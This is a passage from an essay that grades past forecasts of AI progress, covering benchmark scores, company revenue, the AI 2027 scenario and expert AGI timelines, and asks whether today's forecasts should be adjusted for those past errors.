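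He blames his own errors on two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed the pace would fall partway back to the old trend, but it didn't. He also misread how test scores grow. On a typical test, steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant factor, so the percentage rises slowly near zero and quickly in the middle. If the odds double every three months, a score that starts at 2% gains only two points in the first quarter, but in the sixth it rises from 40% to 57%. A forecast that extends the early gains in a straight line will be far too low.

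Another group avoided this error. Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of AI progress during 2025. Most of them followed AI news, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for the score on FrontierMath, a math test, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of research engineering. They overestimated the score on one coding test by 7 points and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20.

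The forecasters were much less accurate about outcomes other than test results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges company leaders more harshly than Todd does. Of the eleven prominent public predictions it tracks, five had been resolved by September 2026, and four of those were wrong. The wrong predictions included Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI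 would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. A prediction with a deadline counts as a complete miss even if it comes true six months later. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei's forecast looks merely late within those companies. The Ledger also deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, and cautious ones rarely get much attention, so five cases chosen that way can't give a failure rate for company leaders.

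The fourth missed forecast came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Hinton was therefore wrong that radiologists would no longer be needed, but this growth doesn't show whether software could read scans better than they do, because a hospital might buy such software and still need radiologists.

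Forecasts of economic effects have been both too high and too low. Most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. But AI companies' revenue has exceeded nearly everyone's estimates, including those in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Open Philanthropy's analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

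In other respects, *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Its creators estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which Todd considers close enough to make it one of the most accurate forecasts. At those rates, automated programming would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028, instead of in March 2027. The estimate deserves some caution because the creators graded their own forecast, and the figure depends on which measures they include. It also covers only the calmer opening of the scenario. Being roughly on schedule until 2027 is limited evidence for the dramatic part that follows, in which advances in AI speed up further AI research.

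### Whether to correct for the error

Adjusting today's forecasts for past errors gives very different dates depending on which past forecast is used. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, about five years later, but they reached 94% in about one year. LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, a wait of 24 years, and dividing that wait by five would move the date to 2031. Simon, however, underestimated the wait for a computer chess champion by a factor of four or five, and correcting for that error would move LEAP's date past 2120.

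Recent records are also biased toward cases where AI arrived sooner than forecast. A forecast that was decades too late is proven wrong as soon as AI does the task, but one that was too early can't be proven wrong until its date has passed. For example, if the researchers who predicted 2054 for famous mathematical problems also predicted 2035 for a household chore that AI won't manage until 2060, that second error won't show until 2035. Questions with fixed deadlines avoid this bias, but most of those in the 2022 tournament remain open.

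The results of a comparison also depend on which subjects the forecasts cover. Test results are easy to score, and AI companies train their models to do well on the same kinds of problem. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists dates from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers, who expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021 and to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2066. Their date was too early for the laundry and about forty years too late for the theorems. Someone who checked only one of these forecasts would probably correct the other in the wrong direction.

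Skill on near-term questions also shows little sign of carrying over to distant ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate. Epoch AI suggests one reason is that two forecasters can expect the same test scores and still disagree about AGI by decades, because one thinks the tests measure most of what matters and the other doesn't. Predicting the scores correctly can't show which of them is right about the tests.

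The errors weaken particular reasons for expecting AGI late. Someone who chose 2050 because she thought AI would need until 2045 to do original mathematics has lost her main reason and should revise her forecast substantially, while someone who chose 2050 because robots are clumsy or AI learns slowly on the job has much less reason to revise. LEAP's members gave their AGI dates in the spring of 2026, after many of the surprises had already happened, so adjusting those dates for the whole error may count part of it twice.

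Revising a forecast after a surprise can go wrong, as it did in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that covers AI, the Metaculus date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. Forecasters had noticed that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, and that training on mathematics and code hadn't taught them to do errands such as booking a flight. Companies didn't have enough chips to keep increasing thinking time at the same rate. These were good reasons to expect slower progress in 2026, but progress sped up and the date moved earlier again.
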